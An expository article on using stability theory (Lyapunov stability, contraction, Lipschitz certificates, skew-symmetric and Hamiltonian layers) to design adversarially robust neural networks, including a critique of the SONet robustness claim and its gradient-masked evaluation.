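# Stability theory as a design tool for robust neural networks: skew-symmetric weights, Lyapunov stability and input-output stability

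## Neural networks as dynamical systems, and what stability can mean

Stability theory, a branch of mathematics and control engineering, studies whether a disturbance to a system dies out, persists or grows. Engineers have long used it to design controllers for aircraft, motors and power grids. Since about 2017, researchers have also applied it to deep neural networks, which compute an answer by passing a list of numbers through many layers. They treat the passage through the layers as motion in time, and choose the weights so that a small change in the input provably changes the output by only a limited amount. A network with this property is robust, meaning that slightly altered inputs still get the same answer.

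Ordinary neural networks are often unstable under small changes to their input. An adversarial example is an input with a perturbation, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a trained network err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, credits two groups with finding the effect independently about a decade ago. Biggio and colleagues found it in support vector machines and neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues found it in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group also gave a partial explanation: each layer can amplify a perturbation a little, and their upper bounds on the combined amplification were very large. Random noise of the same size rarely does any harm, so the problem is worst-case perturbations. The tutorial gives an example using a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in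 ten classes. An ordinary residual network scores the winning class 10.2 above its closest rival, but a perturbation of Euclidean length about 0.07 removes the whole lead.

### Layers as time steps

The link to dynamics runs through the residual network, or ResNet, which He and colleagues introduced in 2016. Its layers add a correction to the state they receive instead of replacing it. In simplified form, a layer computes

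x_next = x + hσ(Wx + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b a vector of biases, and σ an activation function that acts on each component separately, such as tanh or the rectifier ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The factor h > 0 is absent from the original design. Haber and Ruthotto (2019), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, added it, partly to make a continuous reading possible.

A residual network can be read as a discretisation of the differential equation dx/dt = σ(W(t)x + b(t)), with the input as the initial state x(0). Over a short time h, the solution moves from x(t) to x(t) + hσ(W(t)x(t) + b(t)), plus an error of order h². The forward Euler method, the simplest numerical scheme for differential equations, drops the error and repeats the step, so each Euler step is exactly one residual layer. Depth corresponds to time, and a network of N layers approximates the trajectory up to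 time T = Nh. In *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, Murari and Sherry credit the idea to E (2017) and describe training in the same terms. The data points are starting positions, and training searches for a flow that carries them to places where a linear classifier can separate the classes. A neural ODE instead outputs the solution of the differential equation itself, typically at T = 1.

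The correspondence between ResNets and differential equations has limits. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) point out in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* that the designers of ResNets wanted to make very deep networks trainable and did not have differential equations in mind. The state of an ODE also has a fixed dimension, whereas an image classifier has to reduce thousands of pixel values to a handful of scores. Extra layers between the residual blocks do this, and a guarantee for the whole network has to cover them too. Finally, an Euler step can be unstable even when the equation it approximates is stable, which limits the step size h.

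Researchers first used these ideas to improve trainability rather than robustness. By the chain rule, the gradient that updates an early layer contains the product of the Jacobians of all later layers. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how a small change in its input changes its output. If these matrices shrink vectors, the product vanishes with depth and the early layers stop learning. If they stretch vectors, the product can explode. The same product describes how a disturbance travels forward to the output, so a network with exploding gradients also has an unstable output.

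Haber and Ruthotto illustrated the trade-off with three ten-layer networks on two-component inputs, with tanh activations and h = 0.1. A weight matrix whose eigenvalues both equal 2 drove neighbouring inputs apart. With both eigenvalues at −2, all inputs moved towards the origin. This is stable but erases the differences that a classifier needs. A skew-symmetric matrix (one equal to minus its transpose) rotated the inputs and left the distances between them nearly unchanged.

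Their general test for stability requires that the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have no positive real part at any time and that the weights change slowly enough from layer to layer. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, object that the test rests on intuition alone and that "slowly" has no precise meaning. The objection is fair, and it would still apply if the weights did not change at all. Explaining why requires distinguishing several properties that are all called stability.

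### Four properties

Lyapunov stability is a property of an equilibrium, a state x* at which the right-hand side of the differential equation is zero, so that a trajectory that starts there stays there. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that all trajectories that start within δ of x* remain within ε of it for all time. If nearby trajectories also converge to x*, it is asymptotically stable. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at x*, positive around it, and never increases along a trajectory. A trajectory that starts in the region where V ≤ c therefore stays there. The definition is awkward for a classifier because it compares trajectories only with x*, while the trajectory for a given image may start far from it, and because it requires only that some δ exist, however small.

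Contraction compares any two trajectories with each other. In Euclidean distance it means that

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(νt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖ with ν < 0,

for every pair of starting points; with ν = 0 the system is non-expansive. Where does ν come from? Write f for the right-hand side of the equation. The squared distance between two trajectories changes at the rate 2⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩, and in this inner product only the symmetric part of the Jacobian, ½(J + Jᵀ), contributes. The largest eigenvalue of that symmetric part is the logarithmic norm of J, and its largest value over all states serves as ν.

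The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) makes the same distinction between Lyapunov theory, which concerns an equilibrium, and contraction theory, which concerns arbitrary pairs of trajectories. It also defines a looser property, incremental exponential stability, in which the distance between two trajectories stays below a constant C times a decaying exponential times the initial distance. If C exceeds 1, the distance can grow before it decays, so a network with finitely many layers may end while the distance is still larger than it was at the input.

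Input-output stability is defined by how a system turns an input signal u into an output signal y, without reference to its internal state. The system has finite gain γ if ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ for every u, where the norm adds up squares over time. *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (2021) traces the approach to George Zames and Irwin Sandberg. Zames noticed that the amplification of a nonlinear system depends on the input, and introduced the incremental gain, which bounds the difference between outputs: ‖y₁ − y₂‖ ≤ γ‖u₁ − u₂‖ for every pair of inputs. However, later theory dealt mostly with the ordinary gain.

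Robustness requires finite incremental gain, not just finite gain. For example, a function that returns 0 when |u| < 1 and u otherwise has a gain of 1, but its output jumps from 0 to 1 when u reaches 1. *Incremental analysis of nonlinear systems with efficient methods for piecewise-affine systems* (2016) notes that, under its assumptions, finite incremental gain implies finite gain.

Finally, the Lipschitz constant of the finished network F is the smallest number L for which ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ holds for all pairs of inputs. For models that process signals, it is the same as the incremental gain, as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) explains. For an image classifier, it bounds how far apart the class scores of two images can be, relative to the distance between the images.

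Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound on L, usually a poor one. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, tested how poor on a network that they had trained in the usual way. Their bound, already tighter than earlier ones layer by layer, came out about 40 times as large as the steepest slope they could find by searching. (The true constant lies somewhere between the two, so 40 is a ceiling on the looseness.)

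### A stable system that amplifies

Two equations are enough to show that Lyapunov stability gives no useful value of L. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, use the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + αx₂,  dx₂/dt = −2x₂.

Its matrix has eigenvalues −1 and −2 for every value of the coupling α, so the origin is asymptotically stable and every trajectory converges to it. But the solution starting at (0, 1) is x₁(t) = α(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)), x₂(t) = e^(−2t). As x₂ decays, it drives x₁ up to α/4 at time log 2 ≈ 0.69, after which x₁ decays too. With α = 10, a disturbance of size 1 has grown to about 2.5 by that time.

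The matrix is non-normal: it does not commute with its transpose, and its eigenvectors are not perpendicular. For a normal matrix the eigenvalues determine how large a disturbance can be at any time. For a non-normal one they settle only the long run, and *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) points to the Kreiss matrix theorem for bounds on how much growth can come first. A classifier that reads off the state at T = 1 is exposed to exactly this early growth. Direct calculation from the matrix gives:

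| Coupling α | Largest eigenvalue | Logarithmic norm | Peak of x₁ from (0, 1) | Lipschitz constant of the map from t = 0 to t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.79 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 10 | −1 | 3.52 | 2.5 | 2.36 |
| 100 | −1 | 48.5 | 25 | 23.3 |

Unlike the eigenvalues, the logarithmic norm depends on the coupling α. It stays negative, and the system contracts in Euclidean distance, as long as α is below 2√2 ≈ 2.83. Above that value, the same proof of Lyapunov stability still holds, but δ has to shrink roughly like 1/α.

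Rescaling the coordinates can restore contraction. For α = 10, replacing x₂ by 3.6·x₂ makes all distances shrink in the new coordinates. Converting back to the original coordinates introduces a constant factor C = 3.6 into the bound on distances, which allows for the overshoot. The gain is finite for every α but grows without bound as α increases, since a constant input of size 1 to the second equation makes x₁ settle at α/2.

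Running the flow longer, to T = 5 with α = 10, reduces the disturbance in x₁ to about 0.07. But by then the flow has also shrunk the differences between inputs from different classes, and gradients are starting to vanish. A robust classifier therefore needs a numerical value for L at the depth where the network stops, and class scores that are still well separated.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

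With such a number in hand, a proof of robustness for a given input takes a few lines. Let F(x) be the list of class scores, let y be the class with the highest score, and let the margin m be the gap between that score and the second-highest. Now add a perturbation δ to the input. The lead of y over a rival class j is F_y − F_j, which is the inner product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the lead can change by at most √2 · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, and the Lipschitz property caps this at √2·L·‖δ‖. No rival can catch up as long as

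‖δ‖ < m / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues stated this result in 2018. For a network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.8, the radius is 0.8/1.414 ≈ 0.57, so no perturbation of smaller Euclidean length changes the predicted class. If the two components of the small system with α = 100 were class scores, the same margin would give a radius of only 0.024.

Ehrhardt and colleagues, among others, use m/(2L), which gives 0.40 in the first example. This form comes from bounding each score separately. The top score may fall by L‖δ‖ and the rival may rise by L‖δ‖, so the lead may shrink by 2L‖δ‖. The bound is valid but looser than necessary, because L limits the length of the whole vector of changes, and two components of a vector cannot both be as long as the vector. In the worst case, each score changes by L‖δ‖/√2.

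In some settings, however, the factor of 2 is right. If we know only that each score on its own is L-Lipschitz, the factor cannot be smaller. The same is true when perturbations are measured by their largest component. Brau and colleagues give the general factor as 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p is the norm used for both inputs and scores. This equals √2 for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and 2 for the maximum norm (p = ∞). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, derives its radius for general p using Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy-Schwarz.

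The certified radius depends on the margin m and the Lipschitz constant L only through their ratio. Multiplying all scores by ten makes both m and L ten times larger and leaves the radius unchanged, so a large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. The inequality also gives a lower bound on L when an attack succeeds. The attack on the CIFAR-10 photograph eliminated a lead of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz classifier in the comparison by Brau and colleagues has a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the attack on the ordinary network succeeds.

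They caution that the certificate guarantees a stable answer but not a correct one, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified ball.

### Certified and empirical accuracy

Hence the usual measure combines the two. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and provably classifies the same way throughout that radius; with the certificate above, this means a margin greater than √2·L·ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. The true share of correctly classified inputs with no adversarial example within ε lies between these two figures. Weak attacks can make the empirical figure too high, and a loose bound on L can make the certified figure too low. Computing the true share exactly is infeasible for large networks, as Katz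 and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has such an adversarial example is NP-complete.

A certificate is valid only if L is a true upper bound in the code as well as in the theory. The power method, a common way to compute the largest stretch of a weight matrix, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a certified radius. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration by Tobler and colleagues in which flaws in a published certifier led it to certify a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test set (images of handwritten digits) at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

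Three attacks recur in the experiments on stable networks:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the input in small steps that increase the classification loss, and after each step projects the result back into the allowed ball around the original.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches by optimisation for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, with a penalty on the class scores in place of a fixed radius.
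- SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, needs no gradients from the model. It estimates a direction of attack from the outputs at randomly perturbed inputs.

SPSA is worth including because PGD and CW both rely on the gradients of the network under attack. Those gradients can be useless for finding adversarial examples even when such examples exist, a defect called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) lists several causes, including vanishing and exploding gradients in defences that evaluate a network many times and feed each output into the next evaluation. This is uncomfortably close to a description of a deep discretised flow. Meunier and colleagues mention two proposals from 2020 that claimed certain discretisation schemes have the advantage of making gradient attacks harder to compute. Neither proposal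 came with a proof, and gradient masking would also be expected to make these attacks harder.

A common way to check whether a defence is hiding its gradients is to compare white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, with black-box attacks, which use only its outputs or a substitute model. White-box attacks should do at least as well because they use more information. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong sign of hidden gradients when black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail.

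## Skew-symmetric weights with monotone activations: the proof and what it leaves open

One way to build stability into a network is to make its weight matrix A skew-symmetric (also called antisymmetric), meaning that Aᵀ = −A. For the linear equation dy/dt = Ay, the squared length of the state changes at the rate 2yᵀAy. Since yᵀAy is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so yᵀAy = yᵀAᵀy = −yᵀAy and must be zero. The length of y therefore never changes. The difference between two solutions is also a solution, so the distance between them never changes either. The flow is a rotation, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 at every depth.

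But a linear network can compute only linear functions, so researchers applied an activation function to Ay and hoped to keep most of this property.

### The antisymmetric layer

Haber and Ruthotto proposed the layer

y_next = y + hσ(½(K − Kᵀ − γI)y + b),

where K is any square matrix and I is the identity. Subtracting the transpose makes K − Kᵀ skew-symmetric whatever K is, so training can adjust K freely with no constraint to enforce. This costs about half of the weights: a skew-symmetric matrix of size n has n(n − 1)/2 free entries instead of n². The small constant γ ≥ 0 adds damping, which offsets a slight instability of the forward Euler step.

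Their case for the design rests on the three ten-layer networks described earlier, whose weight matrices (with a semicolon between rows) were

K₊ = [2, −2; 0, 2],  K₋ = [−2, 0; 2, −2],  K₀ = [0, −1; 1, 0].

The rotation K₀ has eigenvalues ±i, and Haber and Ruthotto concluded that the eigenvalues should have real parts close to zero. But the test was easy for K₀, because every input had length at most 0.5, a range in which tanh is nearly linear (its slope stays above about 0.78), and the total time T = 1 is less than a sixth of a full turn.

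Ordinary weight decay does not ensure their other condition, that the weights change slowly with depth, because it penalises large weights rather than sudden changes. Their example is a layer that rotates the features by 90 degrees while its neighbours leave them unchanged. Removing this layer would change the output drastically, although removing one layer from a very deep network should have little effect. They therefore added a penalty proportional to the sum of ‖K_j − K_(j−1)‖² over successive layers.

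A skew-symmetric matrix has to be square. To admit other shapes, Haber and Ruthotto paired the state y with an auxiliary state z:

dy/dt = σ(Kz + b),  dz/dt = −σ(Kᵀy + b).

Stacking y and z gives the weight matrix [0, K; −Kᵀ, 0], which is skew-symmetric for any shape of K. If y has 100 components and z has 40, K is a 100 × 40 matrix.

### The SONet theorem

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, turned the paired block into a defence against adversarial examples. They called the network SONet, for Stabilized neural ODE Network. Each block takes an input x, adds an auxiliary state z, and solves

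d/dt [x; z] = σ((A − γI)[x; z]),  A = [0, −Wᵀ; W, 0],

up to a time t₀. The output is z(t₀). Since x and z can have different dimensions, a block can change the size of the representation, which an ordinary neural ODE cannot do.

In Theorem 3.1, Huang and colleagues assume that σ is strictly increasing and that γ is small and positive. They claim that for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that two inputs within ε of each other give outputs within δ, for all t₀ > 0 and any weights. They call the radius ε universal because it does not depend on t₀. Continuity alone would give a radius for each t₀, but those radii could shrink to zero as t₀ grows. They describe the property as Lyapunov stability, but it is stronger because it covers any two inputs.

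The proof begins with the Jacobian. Differentiating the right-hand side gives J = D(A − γI), where D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes σ′ at the current state. All these slopes are positive, so D has an invertible square root, and J is similar to

D^½(A − γI)D^½,

meaning that the two matrices have the same eigenvalues. This much is correct.

Huang and colleagues infer that these eigenvalues have negative real parts because those of A − γI do and D is positive. Haber and Ruthotto reasoned the same way for weight matrices in general. The inference is invalid in general. For example, the matrix [1, −4; 1, −2] has eigenvalues −0.5 ± 1.32i, but scaling its second row by a slope of 0.1 gives [1, −4; 0.1, −0.2], whose eigenvalues are 0.4 ± 0.2i. The conclusion still holds when A is skew-symmetric, because D^½AD^½ is then also skew-symmetric and contributes nothing to the real parts, while the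 remaining term, −γD, makes them all negative. With γ = 0, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary.

Requiring strict monotonicity excludes ReLU, which has slope 0 for negative arguments. With A = [0, −1; 1, 0] and slopes 1 and 0, the Jacobian is [0, −1; 0, 0], and both its eigenvalues are zero. Yet a difference between two trajectories that starts at (0, 1) becomes (−t, 1) after time t, so it grows linearly. Damping of γ = 0.01 bounds the growth, but the difference can still become about 100 times larger.

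For strictly increasing activations, the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts at every state. This does not imply either of the two conclusions that the proof bases on it, that the system is stable and that ‖(x(t), z(t))‖ ≤ ‖(x(0), z(0))‖.

### Why the eigenvalues do not settle it

The eigenvalue test is valid for a linear system with a constant matrix. In the network, the slopes in D change with the state, so a small difference v between two trajectories obeys dv/dt = D(t)(A − γI)v. The eigenvalues at time t describe how v would evolve if the matrix stayed fixed from then on.

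Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contractivity of Neural ODEs* that networks of this class need not be asymptotically stable, let alone contracting, even if D·A has all its eigenvalues in the left half-plane for every possible D. They cite a textbook for a counterexample. Chen (2019) had already remarked in a review, *Ordinary Differential Equations for Deep Learning*, that the conditions behind Haber and Ruthotto's architecture cannot ensure stability in general, though she found the idea inspiring.

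A counterexample with skew-symmetric weights needs only two components. Take A = [0, −1; 1, 0], which is the SONet block with W = 1, and leaky ReLU, an activation with slope 1 for positive arguments and 0.1 for negative ones. Suppose that for a while the first unit has slope 1 and the second has slope 0.1. A difference v between two trajectories then obeys

dv₁/dt = −v₂,  dv₂/dt = 0.1·v₁.

The difference moves along an ellipse on which 0.1·v₁² + v₂² is constant. This ellipse is √10 ≈ 3.16 times as long in the v₁ direction as in the v₂ direction, and a full circuit takes time 2π/√0.1 ≈ 19.87. Starting from (0, 1), the difference reaches (−3.16, 0) after a quarter of that time. If the two slopes then change places, the new ellipse is longer in the v₂ direction. The difference is now at an end of the short axis, so another quarter circuit takes it to (0, −10).

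| Time | Slopes since the previous row | Difference, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4.97 | 1 and 0.1 | (−3.16, 0) | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| 9.93 | 0.1 and 1 | (0, −10) | 10 | 9.47 |
| 19.87 | both phases again | (0, 100) | 100 | about 90 |

Without damping, the eigenvalues are ±0.316i at every moment, and damping makes their real parts negative. The difference still grows tenfold in each cycle without damping and about 9.5-fold with it. If A is multiplied by 10, the first tenfold growth takes 0.99 units of time, so it occurs within a neural ODE that runs to T = 1.

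Biases that depend on the layer can produce this sequence of slopes. Let r(t) be a reference trajectory and set b(t) = c − A·r(t), with c = (1, −1) in the first phase and (−1, 1) in the second. The arguments of the activation are then c + A(y − r), so all trajectories close enough to r have the slopes in the table. The bias changes at a constant rate within each phase and jumps once between them. The weight matrix never changes, so Haber and Ruthotto's smoothness penalty on K is zero.

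With biases like these, no universal radius exists, since each further cycle multiplies the difference again. This objection does not directly apply to a single SONet block, because its parameters stay fixed from time 0 to t₀, but it can apply to a network of several blocks, each with its own weights and biases. The logarithmic norm of the Jacobian bounds the growth, but here it is 0.45 rather than zero, so the bound still allows the difference to grow.

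### Why the state can grow

The bound on the length of the state fails even with fixed weights and no bias. One counterexample uses tanh, A = 10·[0, −1; 1, 0] and the starting state y = (0.5, 1). Then Ay = (−10, 5) and tanh(Ay) ≈ (−1, 1). The squared length initially grows at the rate 2(0.5·(−1) + 1·1) ≈ 1, and the length rises from 1.12 to about 1.43 before it falls again. Damping of γ = 0.01 makes practically no difference.

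Ay is perpendicular to y, as in the linear case, but tanh shrinks the large component more than the small one, so tanh(Ay) is no longer perpendicular to y. The problem is worse with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which is strictly increasing but always positive. With W = 0 and no bias, every component of the state increases for ever, roughly like log(γt)/γ.

Even a valid bound of this kind would not prove the theorem, because it limits the state's distance from the origin, whereas the theorem is about the distance between two states. Huang and colleagues add that the result extends from the Euclidean norm to other norms, up to a constant that depends on the input dimension. For perturbations measured by their largest component, that constant can be as large as √n, or about 55 for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

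Putting the weights and the nonlinearity in separate terms avoids the problem. *Differential equations as models of deep neural networks* (Ruseckas, 2019) studies the equation dx/dt = wx + b − cx³, where c > 0 and the cube acts on each component. The skew-symmetric part of w rotates the state without changing its length, and Ruseckas compares it to a magnetic field, which bends the path of a charged particle but does no work on it. If w is entirely skew-symmetric, the distance between two trajectories cannot grow, because the cubic term can only bring them closer together. In the antisymmetric layer and in SONet, by contrast, σ acts on the result of the rotation and distorts it.

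### What an energy function can rescue

For fixed weights, a better argument replaces length with an energy. Write u = (A − γI)y + b for the argument of the activation, let Φ be a function whose derivative is σ, and define

V(y) = Φ(u₁) + … + Φ(u_n).

For tanh, Φ(u) = log cosh u, which is zero at u = 0 and positive elsewhere. By the chain rule,

dV/dt = σ(u)ᵀ(A − γI)σ(u) = −γ‖σ(u)‖².

The skew-symmetric part drops out as it did in the linear case, with σ(u) in place of y. The proof uses no eigenvalues, and the slopes may vary freely along the trajectory.

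If γ > 0, the matrix A − γI is invertible, so u = 0 at exactly one state, y*. Since tanh(0) = 0, y* is an equilibrium. V is zero at y*, positive everywhere else, and strictly decreasing along every other trajectory. So V is a Lyapunov function, y* is stable, and every trajectory converges to it. Two trajectories that start close enough together stay close until both are near y*, and then both remain near it. For tanh and fixed weights, any given input therefore has a safe radius that does not depend on t₀.

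The proof does not give the size of the radius, but it can be bounded. For an activation with σ(0) = 0 and slopes between m and M, V lies between ½m‖u‖² and ½M‖u‖², so ‖u‖ can never exceed √(M/m) times its starting value. With leaky ReLU that factor is 3.16. Translating from u back to y − y* multiplies the bound by the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch of A − γI. When W is not square, A sends some directions to zero, and this ratio is roughly ‖W‖/γ. With ‖W‖ = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound allows the distance from the equilibrium to grow by a factor of up to about 316. It also covers only the distance to y*, so it does not give a Lipschitz constant for pairs of inputs.

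The safety at large t₀ is also of limited use because the equilibrium y* depends on the weights and biases but not on the input. A block that runs long enough therefore gives nearly the same output for every image.

With γ = 0 nothing is forgotten, because V stays constant and each trajectory keeps to its own energy level. The states remain bounded if the level sets are bounded, as they are for tanh with an invertible A. But two trajectories on neighbouring levels can move at different speeds. Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, worked this out for the equation

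dy/dt = εJ tanh(y),  J = [0, −1; 1, 0].

Every trajectory other than the equilibrium at the origin is a closed loop, and loops with more energy take longer to complete. Near the origin, tanh is nearly linear and one circuit takes about 2π/ε. Far from the origin, tanh limits the speed, and a loop that crosses the axes at distance r takes about 4r/ε. Two trajectories that start close together on different loops therefore drift out of phase until they are on opposite sides. This takes longer if the initial gap is smaller, but their greatest separation is still about the diameter of the loop.

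This network's weights do not change with depth, and its state changes as slowly as desired if ε is small enough. The sensitivity of the final state to the initial one still grows without limit as depth increases. Galimberti and colleagues used the example to challenge a conjecture from work on antisymmetric recurrent networks, that constant weights and a slowly varying state would rule out exploding gradients. The example also undercuts Haber and Ruthotto's condition that weights should change slowly. The growth is much milder than in the switching example because the phase difference increases linearly with time, not exponentially.

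### Hamiltonian networks

These energy-conserving networks belong to a wider family. In mechanics, a Hamiltonian system has the form dy/dt = J∇H(y), where H is the energy and J is skew-symmetric. The state always moves at right angles to the direction in which H increases fastest, once J has turned it, and H stays constant as a result. Galimberti, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2021), in *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks*, chose H as the sum of log cosh(Ky + b) over components, which gives

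dy/dt = JKᵀ tanh(Ky + b).

If K is skew-symmetric and invertible, choosing J so that JKᵀ = I gives back the undamped antisymmetric network. An invertible skew-symmetric matrix must have even size, so an odd number of features is padded with one extra component that starts at zero.

Choosing J and K separately gives the network about twice as many parameters per layer, but it needs fewer layers. On the Swiss roll, a toy problem in which two classes wind around each other in the plane, four antisymmetric layers classified 79.7% of test points correctly, while four layers of one of the new designs classified 98.9% correctly. With 64 layers, both reached 100%. On MNIST, the new design and Haber and Ruthotto's paired block both scored about 98.2% with 16 layers, so the restriction on the weights reduces accuracy little on easy problems.

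For constant weights, the same paper proves that the Jacobian has purely imaginary eigenvalues and is diagonalisable, which excludes the kind of growth seen with ReLU. The paper acknowledges that slopes that vary along the trajectory can invalidate the conclusion for gradients, so it also reports measurements from a 64-layer network trained on another two-dimensional toy problem. Over 960 training steps, the norm of the derivative of the final state with respect to earlier ones stayed between 1 and 17, or between 1 and 37 when all layers shared the same weights. This is good for training, since the gradients vanished in an ordinary fully connected network with 32 layers and its accuracy stuck at 50%. It is less reassuring for robustness, because a network with a Lipschitz constant of 37 and a margin of 0.8 has a certified radius of only 0.015. A footnote in the paper credits Haber and Ruthotto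 with showing that marginal stability guarantees reduced sensitivity to adversarial attacks, but their eigenvalue condition does not establish this.

The second Hamiltonian paper replaced the eigenvalue analysis with a proof about the sensitivity itself. Let S be the matrix of derivatives of the final state y(T) with respect to an earlier state y(T − t), with one column for each component of y(T). At t = 0, S is the identity. As t increases, S changes at the rate KᵀDKJᵀS, where D again holds the slopes. If J does not change with depth, substituting this into the derivative of SᵀJS makes all the terms cancel, so that

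SᵀJS = J

at all times. A matrix with this property is called symplectic. Taking norms on both sides gives ‖J‖ ≤ ‖S‖²·‖J‖, and hence ‖S‖ ≥ 1. The result holds for any depth and any K and b, including ones that vary from layer to layer. It explains why gradients do not vanish in such networks, which was the purpose of the design.

For the antisymmetric layer, J depends on K, so the theorem does not apply when K changes with depth. A shorter argument covers that case. Without damping, the Jacobian D·A has zeros on its diagonal because A does, so its trace is zero. A flow whose Jacobian always has zero trace preserves volume, so if S shrinks some directions, it must stretch others. An undamped antisymmetric network therefore either preserves all small distances, as a rotation does, or amplifies some of them. In the switching example, one cycle multiplies differences in the first component by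 0.1 and differences in the second by 10.

The same example shows that ‖S‖ ≥ 1 guarantees only that at least one direction does not shrink, while the others can shrink by any amount. The bound also applies to the whole state, but a SONet block returns only z. In the block's linear version with W = 1, γ = 0 and z(0) = 0, the output is x(0)·sin t₀, which is zero for every input at t₀ = π.

For robustness, what matters is an upper bound on ‖S‖, and the symplectic structure supplies none. Galimberti and colleagues derive one by other means:

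‖S‖ ≤ √n·exp(QT), with Q = s√n·max‖K‖²‖J‖,

where s bounds the slope of the activation and the maximum is over all depths. In their two-dimensional example with εT = 10, this comes to about two million. The symmetric part of the Jacobian gives e⁵ ≈ 148 for the same case, so much of the two million is slack. They use the bound as a reason to penalise large weights during training, which is sensible but leaves the trained network without a useful certificate. *Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems* (2024) repeats the lower bound for a related architecture and likewise recommends a penalty on the weights, since gradients could still explode.

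An upper bound below 1 on the sensitivity of the output to the input is possible only if the lower bound is given up. *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs* (2022) modifies the Hamiltonian equation so that trajectories contract, and proves that this sensitivity is at most e^(−ρT/2), where ρ > 0 sets the rate of contraction.

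## The skew-symmetric network under attack

Huang and colleagues tested SONet in 2020 and got opposite results depending on the attack. They started from ResNet10, a small residual network with a first convolution, four residual blocks of two convolutions each, and a final linear layer. SONet replaces all ten layers with skew-symmetric ODE blocks. A second network, SOBlock, replaces only the first convolution, using a single such block. The researchers trained both networks only on ordinary images and solved the equations with DOPRI5, a numerical method that adjusts its own step size, at an error tolerance of 0.1.

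For comparison, they trained ResNet10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network for giving different outputs on an image and an adversarially perturbed copy. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for the versions with 64 channels and, for TRADES, the heavier of two penalties. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels.

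| Attack | SONet | SOBlock | ResNet10 with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36% | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62% | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25% | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| CW | 11.20% | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 15.10% | 11.68% | 65.97% |

SOBlock had no adversarial training, yet under 20-step PGD, then a common test, it was 17 points more accurate than the TRADES network. It was also 15 points more accurate on clean images. But CW found an adversarial example for every image that SOBlock had classified correctly.

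Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 had already lowered accuracy by half a point on the TRADES network and 37 points on SONet, so the 20-step attack had missed many adversarial examples for SONet. Results from SPSA, a gradient-free attack, also suggest that PGD overstated SOBlock's robustness. Huang and colleagues ran SPSA for only 20 iterations with 32 random samples each, yet it did far more damage to SOBlock than 1,000 steps of PGD. On the TRADES network, PGD was the stronger attack, as expected.

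The full SONet kept 11.20% accuracy under CW, but the 32-channel version fell to 0%. The CW and SPSA comparison includes no ResNet10 with ordinary training, so it can't show whether the skew-symmetric weights accounted for even the 11.20%.

### How an adaptive solver misleads an attack

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues tried different solvers. They put the skew-symmetric block at the front of a much larger network, WRN-34-10, and trained a new model for each solver. They did the same with a neural ODE without skew-symmetric weights. The two fixed-step solvers, Euler and fourth-order Runge-Kutta (RK4), covered the interval from 0 to 1 in a single step.

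| Block | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-symmetric | Euler | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Skew-symmetric | RK4 | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Skew-symmetric | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Skew-symmetric | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Euler | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | RK4 | 87.78% | 0% | 0% |
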